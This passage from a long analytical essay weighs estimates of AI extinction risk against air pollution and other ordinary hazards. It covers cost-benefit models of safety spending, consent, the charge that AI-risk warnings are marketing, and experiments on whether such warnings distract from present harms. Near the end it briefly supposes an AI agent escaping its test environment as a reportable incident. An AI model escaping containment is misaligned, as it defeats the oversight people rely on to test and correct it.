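Berg thought prudence was sensible when nobody had data, but many critics think the warnings about AI go well beyond prudence. Gizmodo answered Coxon by pointing to greenhouse gases and a war, which already endanger people. Others said the warnings were advertising for AI companies, or drew attention away from the harm AI does now. These complaints are independent, since a warning can be good advertising and still describe a danger greater than air pollution.

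### Whether ordinary hazards are worse

A yearly extinction risk of about 0.1% has the same expected death toll as air pollution. The table ranks the expected deaths under three estimates of extinction risk from AI among the death tolls of ordinary hazards, again assuming a population of eight billion.

| Hazard | Yearly chance of extinction | Deaths per year, counted or expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by Hubinger's estimate | at least 1.05% | at least 84 million |
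| Air pollution | not applicable | 7.9 million |
| AI, by the tournament specialists' estimate | 0.039% | 3.1 million |
| Work | not applicable | 2.93 million |
| Heat | not applicable | 546,000 |
| AI, by the superforecasters' estimate | 0.0049% | 390,000 |

AI ranks first by a factor of more than ten on Hubinger's estimate, but last on the superforecasters' estimate, at about a twentieth of the risk from air pollution.

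The table leaves out AI disasters with survivors. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Subtracting their 0.38% for extinction leaves 1.75% for disasters with survivors. Each of these would kill at least 800 million people, which adds about 180,000 expected deaths a year and moves AI just above heat in the table. The specialists' total would rise to about 4 million a year, still only half of air pollution's.

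Age matters too, because air pollution mostly kills older people, while extinction would also kill every child. If a typical pollution death takes away 20 years of life and a typical death in an extinction takes away 40, the break-even risk falls from 0.1% a year to 0.05%, which is still slightly above the specialists' figure.

These corrections change the result by a factor of two or less, whereas Hubinger's estimate is more than 200 times the superforecasters'. Whether ordinary hazards are worse therefore depends on which serious estimate is right, and the death tolls can't tell us that.

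A government also needs to know more than the relative size of risks to decide where to spend its money. Cleaner stoves and filters on power plants reliably save lives, but nobody knows how much a given sum spent on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction.

### Tiny probabilities and invented ones

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) does a similar calculation for the release of GPT-5. If the release had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. He calls that "an awful lot of corpses" for one product, but he is not willing to forbid the release based on that calculation alone.

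His hesitation comes from an old problem. Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however small the chance of getting it. In Nick Bostrom's modern version, a mugger who forgot his weapon promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward if his victim hands over a wallet today. The victim doesn't believe him, but however small a probability the victim assigns to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has a favorable expected value. Something is wrong with a rule that requires handing it over, though decision theorists disagree about what.

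Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far too large for this objection to apply. Nuclear regulators routinely act on probabilities thousands of times smaller. The objection does apply to a risk of 10^−30, which Häggström would ignore.

The greater weakness of the AI figures is that they are guesses, so the death tolls calculated by multiplying them by eight billion people are no more reliable. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price replies that risk managers often have to use rough expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in the loss of the crew, so the engineers' guess was much better.

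But those engineers had designed the parts, tested them and seen some of them damaged on earlier flights. Nobody has that experience with superintelligence. The expected-deaths calculation is therefore more useful for finding how high AI's yearly extinction risk must be for it to outrank air pollution. The threshold is 0.1%, and readers can then judge whether the arguments and evidence support a risk above that.

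### Counting people who have not been born

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild a civilization that might last for a very long time.

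Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If we use that number instead of eight billion, a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1.3 billion would be as bad as air pollution. Every estimate in the table would then put AI far ahead of air pollution, but asteroids, with a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in a billion, would also outrank it.

Some philosophers reject any calculation that counts the future lives extinction would prevent, because a person who never exists has not lost anything. Others accept that future people matter but worry about what the argument demands. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say it implies that humanity should reduce the risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending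 much more on preventing catastrophes. Häggström has come to a similar view and now considers future generations an impractical detour, since anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2030 has little need to appeal to the distant future.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly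 0.3%.

His model has a single extinction risk that arrives after ten years. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Devoting an entire year's GDP to the problem would remove half of that avoidable part. By Jones's approximation, some spending is worthwhile if

(effectiveness × years of spending) × (avoidable risk × value of life) > 1

After adjusting for the ten-year wait, a life is worth about 120 times a year's income, so the left side is (0.5 × 10) × (0.005 × 120) = 3. The full model's optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, without counting future generations. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises it to 29.5%.

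Jones does not know the true values, so he ran the model 10 million times with random ones, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

The forecasters' disagreement about risk leads to very different budgets in the baseline model. Hubinger's 10% gives a budget of about 40% of GDP. The specialists' estimate of about 0.39% over ten years gives 5.6%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.049% gives zero, because the best budget in this model is zero when the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%.

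That zero depends on the pessimistic assumption about effectiveness. If the first dollars were about five times as effective as Jones assumes, spending would be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate of the risk. Effectiveness that high seems quite possible for a young field of research, but nobody has measured it.

In an earlier paper, Jones asked how large a one-time extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster growth. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer can therefore accept his method and still favor developing it.

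### Risking other people's lives

A calculation of expected deaths leaves out who decides to run a risk and who benefits from it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two relatives. The driver asks first, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

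Doctors get informed consent before exposing patients to risk, but that is hard to extend to everyone on Earth. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any large project, but without vetoes some people run a risk they never agreed to. Häggström concludes that developers instead need democratic consent, given by voters who know about the danger in elections where it is a central issue. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

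People near xAI's turbines in Southaven did not agree to breathe the exhaust, so lack of consent is common to ordinary pollution and the risk of extinction from AI. But those people can at least sue or move away, which no one could do in response to human extinction.

Häggström also warns against setting an acceptable risk separately for each product. If every new model from every company had a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be below one half.

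### The charge that warnings are marketing

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks argued that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which drives out start-ups and free models. He repeated the charge in August 2026 and called a proposed AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. He said it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China.

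After Coxon resigned, Sacks took a different line, writing that Anthropic's stock offering must be paused until the whistleblower's claims could be investigated, according to The Next Web. But there was little to investigate. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon gave no emails, screenshots or specific incidents of negligence, and quoted another reporter who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company. This criticism is fairer than the marketing charge because it concerns the missing evidence rather than the speaker's motives.

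The Pentagon's Emil Michael attributed the post's success to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other anxieties, and he did not accuse anyone of marketing either (*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, The Next Web, 2026). His department was moving its classified work away from Anthropic because the company would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. That dispute is not evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

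The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, argued in September that talk of extinction is marketing for Anthropic. It said such talk makes the company's product look powerful and invites regulation that would cripple competitors, just as OpenAI was taking the lead with a new model. It also reported that three groups campaigning for AI restrictions shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and that all three had links to funding from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with anyone.

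The quick reposts are weak evidence of a plot. Groups that campaign on AI risk would likely share such a post immediately anyway, and Tallinn has funded work on the subject for years. Even The Daily Wire wrote that people should take the concerns seriously.

AI developers do have a commercial motive for such warnings, though, because saying that a product might take over the world also makes it sound capable of ordinary office work, such as accounting. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing" before an offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

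### What the warnings cost

The warnings are much older than the stock offering, and most of them would have made poor advertisements. Altman published his long before OpenAI had anything to sell, and Hinton left Google so he could speak about the risks. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. In one of them, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which reached about a million people.

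Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and the company's warnings have given its opponents material to use against it. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, sent a letter asking Anthropic to pause its offering in October, citing its own statements that AI might be advancing faster than society could control it. *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026) describes the letter but leaves open whether those statements were a "stealth marketing campaign". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The offering still went ahead at a price above the expected range, so these consequences were bearable.

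Gavin Baker, an investor, complained on a podcast in August that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making it harder to build data centers. Sacks said on the same podcast that the warnings were a way to eliminate competition. Both could be right if the warnings hurt the industry but hurt Anthropic's rivals more. That strategy would be very risky for Anthropic, which has promised to buy so much computing power.

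The regulatory part of the charge is easier to check because proposed rules are public. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) sided with him on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

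Exempting small firms addresses only part of Sacks's argument. Anthropic's most serious competitors are large, and a rule that made it hard to release a very capable model for free could help Anthropic even if every start-up were exempt. Amodei says he wants to leave room for such models while dealing with their specific risks, and the details of the bills his company supports will show whether he means it.

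Other developers have often wanted less regulation. MacInnes points out in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had recently attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers where the US government promoted a hands-off approach. This fits poorly with the idea of an industry-wide plan to get strict rules, but it also makes the companies' calls for international coordination look less sincere.

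A company's motive to exaggerate is a reason to give its testimony less weight. If Anthropic would issue the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning isn't evidence of danger or of safety. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, wrote to world leaders that the debate ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments should step in either way, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But how they should step in depends on which view is right, because hype before a stock sale is a matter for a securities regulator, and a real chance of extinction calls for something closer to a nuclear inspector.

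### The charge of distraction

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object that talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from people the companies are already hurting. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, they wanted research and policy to focus on preventing the technology from being used to hurt people. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they argue that AI's promoters and its doomsayers both treat AI as enormously powerful, and that neither group has shown that it is.

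Bender repeated the argument to the BBC in May 2026. She said AI companies were telling people to look elsewhere, "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

The distraction argument holds only if attention is limited, so that time spent on extinction reduces the time spent on present harms, and if present harms deserve that time more. The expected-deaths table bears on the second condition. A person who accepts Hubinger's estimate could say that attention to discrimination and data center pollution distracts from extinction. Bender and Hanna would reject his estimate, so their case depends on their doubts about AI's power as well as on whether extinction warnings divert attention.

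Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on attention. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
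| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

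Headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. Across the groups in the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

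One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just missing the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. The larger third study found an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

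So reading a few frightening headlines probably doesn't make people care much less about present harms. But participants could rate every danger highly, while a legislator with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The experiments also measured opinions after a single reading, not after months of coverage.

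The evidence from 2026 is rough, but concern about power bills and concern about extinction seem to have grown together. Lichtenberg reports that most Americans turned against new data centers in February and March, and that 77% were worried about electricity prices by the time Coxon resigned. Governors of both parties had moved to restrict construction over the summer. Nobody knows how much more attention power bills would have received without the extinction warnings.

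In reply to the distraction argument, Price says that governments should deal with both kinds of risk, partly because rules made now will limit what is possible later. Some measures address both. For example, a law requiring developers to report serious incidents would cover a chatbot that harms a teenager as well as an agent that escapes its test environment. But this reply leaves open how to divide limited money between the two.

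### Nuclear power and mistakes that can be undone

The AI researcher Andrew Ng worries that exaggerated warnings about AI will lead to deaths. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he argues that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear power. Countries then built fewer reactors and burned more fossil fuel, and he says the resulting air pollution caused millions of premature deaths. He worries that fear of AI will similarly delay its benefits to many people. He respects those who sincerely believe AI could cause extinction, but is angry at companies seeking regulatory capture and at groups that test which messages will turn the public against AI.

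Ng gives no source for the number of deaths, and fear was only one reason that utilities stopped ordering reactors. High construction costs were another. But his basic point is sound. Not building a nuclear plant avoids the risk of a meltdown, but the coal plant that replaces it kills people. Those deaths rarely make the news, and a regulator who considers only the reactor's risks would miss them.

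Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. About 63 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 6.3 million deaths that AI could have prevented. To prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, a one-year delay would have to reduce the probability of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points. That is 1/125 of the total risk if Hubinger's estimate of 10% is right, but about a fifth if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, which is a lot to expect from a one-year delay.

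Price would object that this sum treats two different mistakes alike. A country that was too afraid of nuclear power can still build reactors, although it can't undo the deaths from smoke. After an extinction, nobody is left to change the policy. He compares the situation to an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse. On this view, people who want to dismiss the danger should need stronger evidence than people who want to take it seriously. Jones cites related work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if the damage it might do is irreversible.

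That is a good argument for some caution, but not for any particular amount. Price suggests that a risk to the whole species should be no higher than the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million. No developer could show today that its AI meets that limit, and enforcing it might stop advanced AI for decades, causing the kind of unseen deaths that Ng describes.

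Delay is also worth more if people use it well, as Berg and his fellow biologists did by agreeing on safety rules for their DNA experiments. A pause in AI development that produced better tests or a working method of alignment could be worth millions of lives, while one that only postponed the same systems would have most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits.
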